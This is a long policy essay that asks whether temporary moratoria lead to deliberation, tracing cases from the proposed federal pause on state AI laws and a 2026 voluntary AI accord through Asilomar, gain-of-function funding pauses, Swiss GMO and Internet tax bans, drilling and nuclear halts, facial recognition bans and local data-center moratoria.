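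The ban would have paused state AI rules while development of the technology continued. It did not require Congress to write national rules in the meantime, and it would have ended only when ten years had passed. It would have been a very long version of the "hard" moratoria that Watts criticizes. Supporters cited the Internet tax moratorium as a precedent and argued that a company can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of AI laws.

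California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, and Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". A company that operates in both has to work out which of its tools each state's rules cover, and more states may adopt their own rules.

But states have agreed on some things without a federal ban. Latham & Watkins note that California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which gives federal officials a definition to consider. This agreement shows that state laws need not keep diverging, though the states may have copied one another, so it isn't evidence that the number is right. Congress can also learn from how the state laws work, and a ten-year ban would have prevented much of that.

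The bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 was more defensible as a pause because it would last three years, not ten, and come with a federal framework. By writing the framework, its drafters had done some of the work that a pause is supposed to allow. The three-year limit could prompt Congress to review the framework, but Congress could also extend the pause without studying how the framework had performed.

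Congress has not used the time since 2025 to pass a national framework. No ban took effect, so Congress faced no deadline to decide. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but might not move quickly. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse at the end of the month in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

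Congress had deliberated earlier through a bipartisan House task force, which published a long report in December 2024 with principles and proposals for AI legislation. By September 2026, according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson considered its proposals "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology and the difficulty of reaching agreement. If 21 months was enough to make them obsolete, members of Congress could hardly have known in 2025 what states would need to regulate in 2035. Congress also had no deadline for voting on the task force's work, so nothing prevented the evidence from becoming outdated.

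### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a committee of board members to review the results. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities, check whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.

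Duball's account of the accord gives no dates for these steps and reports no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the accord says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The nearest thing to a deadline was the expectation around the signing that Trump would choose an official to lead AI policy within three or four days, reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

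The accord could have set dates for the easy steps without setting them for the hard ones. The companies might reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well, so a fixed date could produce a superficial audit. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". But each company could have promised to name its auditor within three months and publish the scope of the first audit within six. Outsiders could then see whether the companies were doing what they had agreed, even if the audit methods were imperfect.

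Without such dates, a company that has not hired an auditor after a year has missed no deadline. The accord also gives Congress little reason to hurry. Duball calls it a stopgap until there is federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Because the accord has no end date, it can last as long as the people who prefer it stay in charge.

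## Pauses in biological research

Biologists have twice agreed to stop some of their own experiments, in 1974 and 2012, and the American government has twice suspended funding for similar work, in 2014 and 2025. The 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months cited pauses in such research among its precedents. These pauses are useful for judging whether a pause produces deliberation because their organizers said what the time was for, and each pause either ended in a written rule or is supposed to.

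### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. No law backed the request, but laboratories generally complied.

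The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider drafting guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Working groups had prepared reports on different classes of experiment. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. The original halt therefore lasted about seven months.

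Dozens of biologists protested that the NIH committee's first full draft, from the summer of 1975, was weaker than what had been agreed at Asilomar. The committee wrote a stricter version, and the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing on it in February 1976 before issuing the guidelines that June. This is good evidence of deliberation, since the draft changed in response to criticism that anyone could read. The guidelines were also better considered than what came before, since no earlier federal rule covered these experiments.

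However, the guidelines were based on little evidence. Nobody had measured how well the engineered bacteria would survive outside a laboratory, so the committee had to rank experiments by judgment. The guidelines also came out before the NIH published its draft environmental impact statement, the document in which American agencies usually compare alternatives.

Better evidence came after work had resumed. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria that most laboratories used was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

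James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium a mistake, and the relaxation of the guidelines gives that view some support. But nobody could have been sure in 1974 that the danger was small, and a rule that officials loosen as evidence comes in is working roughly as it should. A stronger objection to pauses is that the halt gave scientists time to write a provisional rule but didn't show whether the danger was real. Much of the evidence on that came from scientists working under the guidelines.

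### Who decided at Asilomar

Asilomar's organizers confined the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Nearly everyone there was a scientist, though a few lawyers and some journalists also attended. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright extended this criticism in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that once the participants had defined the problem as containing microbes, it became a technical one that biologists were the natural people to solve.

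The organizers had a fair, practical reason to keep the meeting's agenda narrow. They had less than four days, and a meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings would probably have settled nothing. But that doesn't explain why no other forum took up the remaining questions before the research expanded.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon showed that people outside the field could handle at least the safety question. In July 1976, after Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council called a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The council appointed a board of residents who had no part in the research. They heard from scientists on both sides and recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead, with a few safeguards beyond those the NIH required. The council adopted an ordinance the next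 month. The residents took about as long as the scientists had before Asilomar and reached a similar conclusion, but they could defend it to neighbors who had distrusted the experts.

In the late 1970s, Congress considered several bills that would have made the guidelines law for everyone, including private companies, but passed none of them. Federal policy still generally does not cover privately funded research, except through a program that controls listed pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

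About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organizers put biological weapons on the agenda and invited many more people from outside molecular biology than in 1975. Participants also discussed "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Two months earlier, dozens of scientists had warned against creating it. Their warning came before anyone could make such microbes, so a halt would disrupt very little existing research.

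The 1976 guidelines are still in force, in revised form, but the NIH has begun to replace them. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency announced the effort in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions and took comments online before it published a draft on August 19, 2026. It took comments on the draft until October 19. An NIH comparison (2026) shows that the draft would cover known or potential biohazards in general, including natural germs that cause human disease, while the present guidelines cover only work with engineered genetic material. No pause preceded this effort, yet it has had far more public participation than Asilomar did.

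### The flu researchers' 60 days

In 2011, two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one led from Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. An American advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out important details. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so they could explain its benefits and governments could decide how to oversee it.

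The 60-day halt lasted 369 days. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing it to give the public and governments more time to consider the matter. In March, the American government issued a general policy on "dual-use" research, meaning research with peaceful purposes that could also help someone do harm. The advisory board changed its mind that month and supported publishing revised versions of both papers. In December, the NIH held an international workshop on how to decide which projects to fund. On January 23, 2013, the researchers declared the halt over in countries that had settled their rules, but researchers with American funding agreed to keep waiting.

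The extra wait was short, ending on February 21, 2013, when the government published two policy documents covering H5N1 and certain other pathogens (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). One set seven conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. For example, the funder had to be satisfied that the question mattered to public health and that no safer method could answer it. The other was a proposal for how universities should oversee dual-use work, which the government finalized in 2014 after taking comments.

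The researchers had set a date for ending their pause, but in practice they waited for governments to decide. This worked fairly well because the group was small and its members depended on a few public funders who could refuse to pay. Without the 2013 conditions, the same officials would have funded the work through ordinary scientific review. The conditions were better considered than that practice because they required a search for safer alternatives.

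But it covered only research that the health department paid for, and only one kind of flu until the department added another in 2013. The debate had also focused on whether terrorists might misuse the published results, more than on ordinary laboratory accidents. Such accidents led to the next pause only 20 months later.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. On October 17, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The term "gain of function" is broader and can mean any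 genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later let ten of them continue.

The government used the pause to assess the research. The NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the research's risks and benefits, and commissioned a separate paper on its ethics. Gryphon's assessment ran to more than 1,000 pages and covered less risky ways of getting the same knowledge as well as the experiments themselves. The advisory board that had considered the flu papers discussed the assessment and the ethics paper in public meetings. The National Academies also held two public symposia, one near the start of the process and another on the board's draft recommendations. The process therefore met several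 of the tests for deliberation: new evidence, alternatives and outside participation.

The assessment's one large weakness was a shortage of good data on how often people in high-security laboratories make mistakes, so Gryphon could say much more about relative risk than about absolute risk. Suppose an experiment is ten times as dangerous as ordinary work with the same virus. If ordinary work has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic each year, the experiment's chance is one in 100,000, which some people would accept for an important vaccine. If the figure for ordinary work is one in 10,000, the experiment's chance is one in 1,000, which very few would accept. Officials could use the assessment to help decide which experiments to worry about, but not to find out how much risk they were accepting.

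In May 2016, after 19 months, the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra review. It recommended that a panel with varied expertise judge those projects before they were funded. The White House turned this into guidance for agencies in January 2017, days before the administration changed. The health department did not adopt its own framework until December 19, 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

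The pause began in 2014 and lasted three years and two months. The advisory board finished its work about halfway through, and officials took the remaining time to act on its advice. They spent some of that time turning the advice into a procedure, but there is much less public evidence of deliberation in this period than in the first half.

### What the framework missed

The 2017 framework was better thought out than the one it replaced. It covered any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic, whereas the 2013 conditions covered particular flu viruses, and it was based on an assessment that outsiders could read and dispute. The health department was much less open in applying it. The department did not name the panel's members or publish their reasoning, and in 2019 journalists discovered that it had approved two flu projects without announcing the approvals.

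The panel also saw only a handful of projects in its first five years. A project reached it only if the funding agency thought scientists could "reasonably anticipate" that the work would create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office criticized the department for never setting a standard for that phrase, which meant officials could interpret it differently and miss risky work. That year, the advisory board whose earlier advice had led to the framework also said that the definition was too narrow and that broad exemptions, such as the one for vaccine development, should be removed.

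So a long and fairly thorough process produced a rule with a serious gap in how officials decided which projects to review. More deliberation before 2017 might have caught this, since an undefined phrase is an obvious source of trouble. But people could learn how seldom the agencies would refer projects only by using the rule.

The White House invited public comment later in 2023 and issued a new policy on May 6, 2024. The policy combined the separate rules for dual-use and pandemic pathogens and required special review for more kinds of study, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller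 (2024). He found it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

The 2024 policy does well on most measures. Officials had five years' experience with the previous framework, two official critiques of it, and comments from people the new rule would affect. They changed the proposal before making it final. The policy never took effect, so nobody learned how it would work in practice.

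### A replacement due in 120 days

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, 90 days to do the same for a set of rules on buying synthetic DNA, and 180 days to write a strategy for research done without federal money. Nobody could enforce these deadlines in court. Meanwhile, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was complete.

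| Task | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for buying synthetic DNA | August 3, 2025 | Issued November 5, 2026, 15 months late |
| New policy on dangerous pathogen research | September 2, 2025 | Dated July 20, 2026, ten and a half months late |
| Strategy for research without federal money | November 1, 2025 | Handed to a working group in the July 2026 policy |

The third task is the hardest to judge. The July policy says that the working group "will" explore ways to manage the risks of privately funded research, which strongly suggests that no finished strategy existed more than eight months after it was due. The order also called for sending the president a legislative proposal, which the White House could have kept private.

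The 120 days the president allowed look short compared with earlier efforts. The advisory board took 19 months to reach its conclusions in the previous pause, and the 2024 policy came out about 14 months after the board's critique. The July 2026 policy took a similar amount of time, coming out a little over 14 months after the president's order.

Yet lack of time may not be the main explanation. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University and a critic of gain-of-function research, briefly advised the NIH on the new policy and reviewed drafts of it before the agency let him go in August 2025. He told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the White House had no practical reason to miss the date. If a workable draft existed that summer, lack of time does not explain the following eleven months of delay.

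Understaffing is one possible cause of the delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had lost biosecurity staff and that, according to three former officials, it sometimes had nobody working on biosecurity full-time. Opposition from scientists is a less likely cause. Researchers with suspended projects wanted rules that would let them resume, and critics such as Nickels wanted rules that would keep the most dangerous work suspended. The officials responsible therefore faced pressure from both sides to issue rules, but they suffered little from the delay themselves.

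The late DNA rules had a different default outcome. These rules tell buyers to use suppliers that check whether an order could help someone make a dangerous germ. In a letter asking for answers by July 17, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff complained that more than 400 days had passed without a clear sign of a replacement for the 2024 version (Ossoff (2026)). In the meantime, the NIH kept its earlier requirements for the researchers it funds, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes. Research could therefore continue, but the delay left the public with a weaker check for longer.

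### What the extra time changed

The DNA rules appear to have improved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the new system workable in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the 2024 version, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the screening tools and test whether they work, and researchers who buy from uncertified suppliers could lose federal funding for up to five years. The rules still don't bind private laboratories, and the institute's duties depend on funding. The rules also won't be in full force until October 2027, more than two years after the order's deadline.

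The pathogen policy is harder to defend. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research expected to have any of seven results that could seriously harm society, such as making a germ spread more easily. A single independent panel must review projects that might have such a result. This is an improvement on earlier rules, which relied more on the funding agencies. The panel must also report on its recommendations every year, which partly answers Lipsitch's 2024 complaint about secrecy.

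Most of the definition was already in the order of May 2025. The seven results are nearly the same, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute, also describes the policy as largely keeping the order's wording. But officials extended the list to animals and plants, added mirror organisms, and left purely computational research outside the ban unless it involves foreign entities of concern. They also explained "significant negative societal consequences" with examples, including a surge of patients that impairs the health system, and excluded results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely.

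Those explanations address the main objection from 2025 but did not settle it. Several experts had called the order vague and so broad that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health recounted. In August 2026, Lipsitch said the ways officials could apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His opinion carries some weight because he favors strict rules, gave the order cautious support and had thought the 2024 policy fairly clear.

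Others object to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology said it would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The NIH director presented the ban as the policy's main achievement in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A ban avoids the weakness of the 2017 framework, under which officials could approve almost anything they reviewed. But researchers still make the first judgment about which experiments the ban covers.

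The twelve-page policy cites laws and earlier policies but no studies, and it doesn't compare the ban with the 2024 rules or any other alternative. Officials may have made such a comparison privately, but on the public record the 2026 policy was less well considered than the one it replaced, even though it took more than three times as long as the president had allowed. By contrast, the NIH spent many of the same months holding listening sessions and preparing a draft for comment as it revised its old DNA guidelines.

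Completing the policy did not end the pause either. The order had suspended the research "at least" until the policy was complete, and the policy extended the suspension until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the panel. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that suspended projects must wait until then. According to 虎嗅网, there are 40 such projects from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the researchers were studying antibodies.

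The panel was due by October 18, 2026. The deadline for the guidance is unclear because the policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days (until January 16, 2027) and a later section gives them 120 (until November 17, 2026). The NIH told researchers to expect its guidance within 120 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list still advised institutions to watch for it, but the newest entry was dated November 16, the day before the earlier deadline, so the list does not prove that the NIH was late. The NIH had issued guidance on the new DNA rules on November 13, eight days after the White House published them.

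## Temporary bans with an end date

President Trump's 2025 order suspended pathogen research without setting a date for it to resume. Other moratoria have had an end date from the start, and usually a study or set of rules due by then. The table compares seven of these, six imposed by governments and one that Amazon imposed on itself.

| Ban | Planned length | Promised work | Actual end | Result |
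|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing genetically modified crops in Switzerland | Five years from November 2005 | National research program | Still in force, now until the end of 2030 | Program reported in 2012; Parliament still has not settled the terms for growing the crops |
| State and local taxes on Internet access in the United States | Three years from October 1998 | Recommendations from a commission | Became permanent in February 2016 | Commission fell short of the majority it needed |
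| Deepwater oil drilling in the United States | Six months from May 2010 | Safety review and new rules | October 12, 2010, seven weeks early | Two safety rules, later revised |
| Running Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | Three months from March 2011 | Safety review and ethics report | June 2011, but the reactors stayed shut | Law to close every reactor by the end of 2022 |
| Facial recognition and similar tools in New York schools | December 2020 to at least July 2022 | State study, then a decision | September 2023 | Permanent ban on facial recognition; other tools left to school districts |
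| Facial recognition on police body cameras in California | Three years from January 2020 | None | January 2023 | Ban lapsed with no replacement |
| Police use of Amazon's facial recognition | One year from June 2020 | None from Amazon, which hoped for a federal law | Indefinite since May 2021 | No federal law |

### Bans that outlasted their studies

Swiss voters approved the ban on genetically modified crops on November 27, 2005. It stops farmers from growing the crops commercially but allows field trials and the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Scientists could therefore keep gathering evidence during the ban, an advantage over halting the research itself.

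Soon after the vote, the government commissioned a national research program on the crops' benefits and risks. The program was still running in July 2009, when the government proposed extending the ban by three years to allow time to develop "scientific principles", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Parliament agreed. In 2012 the researchers reported no evidence that the crops then on the market harmed health or the environment, though they expected Swiss farmers to gain little money from growing them.

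Parliament extended the ban again anyway, and the reason for it changed. By December 2015 the government wanted to continue the ban until 2021 so that it could work out how to protect farms that avoided the crops and preserve consumers' freedom of choice, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. In 2016 the government proposed confining the crops to particular areas, but Parliament rejected that and accepted only the extension.

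With the fourth extension, to the end of 2025, Parliament gave the government another task, to propose by mid-2024 how to authorize new breeding techniques according to their risk, the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* explains. These techniques include gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Swissinfo reported that the government planned to send Parliament a bill in the first quarter of 2026, at least a year and a half late. The lower house voted 153 to 42 for a fifth extension because work on the new law was not far enough along to avoid a legal vacuum, Swissinfo noted.

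A parliamentary committee wanted this extension to end in 2027. The government argued for 2030, and both chambers agreed, the upper one with no votes against, according to Swissinfo. A bill arriving in early 2026 would have come about 21 months before the 2027 date. That is little time in a country where voters can demand a referendum on a new law, but the 2030 date removes most of the pressure for years. If the ban ends in 2030, it will have lasted five times as long as voters were first told.

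The research was still useful because it showed whether the crops were dangerous. But many Swiss objections were about farming and consumer choice, and a country can reasonably refuse a safe product that few of its farmers want. Parliament could have made that choice openly by passing a permanent ban. Instead, it renewed the temporary one, which kept the crops out without a final decision, and few people had much reason to object.

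The American ban on Internet access taxes paused rulemaking while the activity itself continued. Stupak (2015), in *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, explains that Congress barred states and localities from taxing Internet access for three years and from placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress also set up a 19-member commission of public officials and business executives to recommend a lasting policy, and required a two-thirds majority, or 13 votes, for any formal recommendation. The commission reported in 2000. Its business members and their allies had a simple majority for their plan but fell short of two thirds.

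That voting rule gave any seven members a veto. It was presumably meant to force a compromise between states and business, but failure had different consequences for the two sides. Members who wanted no tax could expect Congress to renew the ban, since letting it lapse would look like a tax increase.

Congress renewed the Internet tax ban at least eight times. The dates in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) show that the ban had already expired before each of the first two renewals, in November 2001 and December 2004. Congress did use some of this time to deliberate. The Tax Adviser (2015) describes months of hearings and debates before the 2007 renewal, which made numerous changes to the law, including to its definition of Internet access. In 2006, federal auditors had reported that taxes had at most a weak effect on whether households bought broadband. This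 undercut one of the main arguments for the ban, but Congress extended it for seven years.

Congress put much less thought into later renewals. It passed three in 2015 alone, all attached to spending laws, and one of them lasted 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). That was too little time to reconsider a tax policy. In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent in a trade law that also phased out the exemption for states with older taxes, as Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* (2016) reports. Supporters of a pause on state AI laws have cited this ban as a precedent. It shows how a pause on rules can become permanent without the agreement it was supposed to allow.

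### After an oil spill and a nuclear accident

In May 2010, while oil was still pouring from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on work at 33 deepwater exploration wells. The department had already produced a short safety report, and the White House edited its summary in a way that wrongly implied that the engineers who reviewed the report supported the moratorium. In June a federal judge blocked the moratorium, finding that the department had not justified such a broad halt. The department issued a new one in July with a fuller explanation and an end date of November 30.

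Officials then held public forums around the country, where they heard from oil companies, academics and environmental groups. On September 30 the department announced two rules. One set standards for cementing wells and for blowout preventers, the heavy valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. The other required companies to have a system for managing safety at work. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12.

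The department finished early partly because it could write the rules itself. Idle rigs were also costing companies money every day, and officials in Louisiana wanted people back at work. But the speed depended on issuing the drilling rule as an interim final rule and taking comments only afterwards. The department had proposed the workplace rule in 2009, before the spill, so the moratorium only sped that rule up.

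Much of the evidence also came too late. The presidential commission on the spill reported in January 2011, and investigators did not publish their examination of the failed blowout preventer until that March. The 2010 rules improved on what came before, but they were a first attempt. The department revised the drilling rule in 2012 after taking comments, wrote much stricter well-control rules in 2016, loosened them in 2019 under a new administration and tightened parts of them in 2023. Even after the ban was lifted, the department did not approve the first new permit for the kind of well it had halted until the end of February 2011, so in practice companies waited about nine months.

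Germany's moratorium followed the Fukushima disaster in Japan. A few months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of German reactors by an average of 12 years. In mid-March 2011 it suspended that decision for three months and had the seven oldest reactors shut down. An eighth was already out of service. The government asked a commission of engineers to check the safety of all the country's reactors and appointed another commission to consider the ethics of energy supply. The ethics commission's 17 members included academics, clergy, politicians and the head of the chemical company BASF.

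Both commissions kept to the timetable. The engineers reported in mid-May that German reactors were better protected against flooding and power failure than the Fukushima plant, though some would not withstand the crash of a large aircraft. The ethics commission held a long televised hearing and reported on May 30, recommending that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament passed a law to that effect a month later by a very large majority.

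It's unclear how much the reports mattered, even though this looks like a model pause. Merkel's coalition announced its own plan in the early hours of May 30, before the ethics commission formally presented its report, although the press had already covered earlier drafts. The governing party had also lost an important state election in late March. The engineers' findings did not point to closing every reactor. Politicians had changed their view of how much risk was acceptable, and the ethics commission's report gave them a reasoned public argument for the new view.

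The decision lasted, and the final three reactors closed in April 2023, three and a half months later than planned because of an energy crisis. But the haste had legal and financial consequences. German courts later held that authorities in the state of Hesse had shut one plant unlawfully, partly because they had not given its owner a hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation over the wider phase-out.

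### Facial recognition in New York, California and at Amazon

Three bans on facial recognition began within a year of one another but ended very differently, in large part because they required people to do different things.

In January 2020, the school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system. New York State then banned schools from buying or using biometric technology, which identifies people by their bodies, until at least July 1, 2022. It also ordered a study, after which the state's education commissioner would decide whether to authorize the technology. Without that authorization, the ban would continue past July 2022.

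The study came out in August 2023, more than a year after the earliest end date. It reported that facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, including children and people of color, and that many school shooters are current students, whom a system designed to spot outsiders would not stop. In September the commissioner banned facial recognition in schools but let districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. This is a good result by most of the measures of deliberation, because officials gathered evidence, used it, and treated differently two kinds of technology whose risks differed. The ban stayed in force until officials made a decision, so the delay did not harm the students the ban protected, but officials also had little reason to hurry.

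In January 2020, California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras until January 1, 2023, but it did not order a study or ask any agency to propose rules. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022, with police groups opposed, and the ban lapsed. The police had given up little under it, because the leading maker of body cameras had already decided in 2019 not to sell face matching on them. The ban protected people from the technology for three years, but legislators had no more evidence when it ended than when it began.

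In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service for a year and said it hoped this would give Congress time to write suitable rules. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. The plan depended on Congress, and a company can't oblige Congress to act by giving up its own sales, especially when police can buy a similar product from another supplier. Amazon could have used the year for work it controlled, such as commissioning independent tests of the system's accuracy and setting conditions for resuming sales.

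### Local bans on data centers

Hundreds of American communities have recently paused construction of data centers, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI models. Residents worry about noise, water, electricity bills and backup diesel generators, and many local zoning codes do not mention data centers. Most of the bans last a year or less, and councils usually say they will use the time to write rules. These bans should be a much better test of temporary bans in general than a handful of famous cases.

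Counts of these moratoria vary widely. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, found 222 local moratoria enacted or proposed by April 2026, about 207 of which covered data centers. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 in July, S&P Global reported. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that summer that had attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, mostly with success, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). By October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted almost 500 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban. Some of the difference is growth, since Bommarito dates 130 of the moratoria to the first four months of 2026. But the two summer counts are far lower than Bommarito's from the spring, so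 the methods must differ too. Small townships that never publicize a ban are probably missing from all four counts.

Bommarito's inventory is the most useful for outcomes because it gives the status of each moratorium. Across all years and types, it lists 31 as replaced by rules, 16 as expired and 4 as rescinded. Several of these are older bans on cryptocurrency mining. The inventory also lists the moratoria in DeKalb and Newton counties, Georgia, as replaced, but both were still in force in April, according to the detailed entries in Moratorium Nation's *Georgia Moratoria* (2026). Excluding those two counties and counting only data-center bans that began in 2025 or 2026, about 16 had been replaced by rules by late April, 10 had expired and one had been rescinded.

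Roughly 60 percent of the bans that had ended led to rules, but that figure probably overstates how often these bans work. A one-year ban adopted in January 2026 would count as finished in April only if the council had ended it early, most likely because its rules were ready. If the council had done nothing, the ban would still count as active. The typical ban in the inventory lasts a year and most were only a few months old, so most of the slow and unsuccessful ones had not ended yet. The 16 bans that led to rules are about 8 percent of the roughly 190 that began in those 16 months. The true rate could be anywhere between 8 and 60 percent, and Bommarito says that the share leading to permanent rules is still unknown.

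Georgia shows what the labels conceal. Of its 24 moratoria, four had ended with permanent rules, four had apparently run out without any and one had been rescinded, while the other 15 were still in force or of uncertain status. The four sets of rules are very different:

- Athens-Clarke County extended its ban once, then allowed data centers in heavy industrial zones with tighter review and cooling systems that reuse their water.
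- Social Circle, a small city, also extended its ban once. It now requires a special permit, an impact study and limits on noise.
- Coweta County let its 180-day ban expire on November 3, 2025, and adopted an ordinance six weeks later.
- Fayetteville took about five weeks to replace its 90-day ban with a permanent one covering every zoning district.

All four count as replacing a moratorium with rules, but a permanent ban adopted in five weeks is much weaker evidence of deliberation than conditions that a county worked out over four months. Fayetteville may still have made the right choice for its residents. Coweta's six-week gap did not matter much unless a developer applied during it.

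Other communities used the time in ways that are easier to judge. East Wenatchee, a city in Washington State, restricted cryptocurrency mining for six months in March 2018 and then imposed a second restriction for a year. It held public workshops and consulted the local electric utility. In November 2019 it adopted permanent limits on noise and location, along with a check that the utility had enough power, which addressed the problems it had named at the start. Mason, a city in Michigan, ended a 90-day ban in less than five weeks because it had written a new zoning district for such businesses, which suggests that councils do not always use all the time they allow themselves.

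Commissioners in Oliver County, North Dakota, lifted a moratorium in March 2025 while staff were still writing the ordinance, during discussions about a tax on coal plants, according to Moratorium Nation's *North Dakota Moratoria*. They imposed a second moratorium for 90 days that May, let it expire, and by spring 2026 were considering a third for 180 days.

Extensions were fairly uncommon at first. Bommarito recorded 17 among 98 moratoria, but many bans had not yet reached their end dates, and several larger cities extended theirs in the fall. Lexington, Kentucky, voted 11 to 0 in October to continue its ban for another year, according to LEX 18's *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027* (2026). Bloomington, Illinois, held two long public hearings on draft rules before its council voted unanimously to extend the ban by two years, as Seils (2026) reported in *Bloomington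 extends data center moratorium by 2 years*. The hearings are a good sign, but two years is a long time to finish a draft that already exists. The council could have kept some pressure on itself by extending the ban for six months instead.

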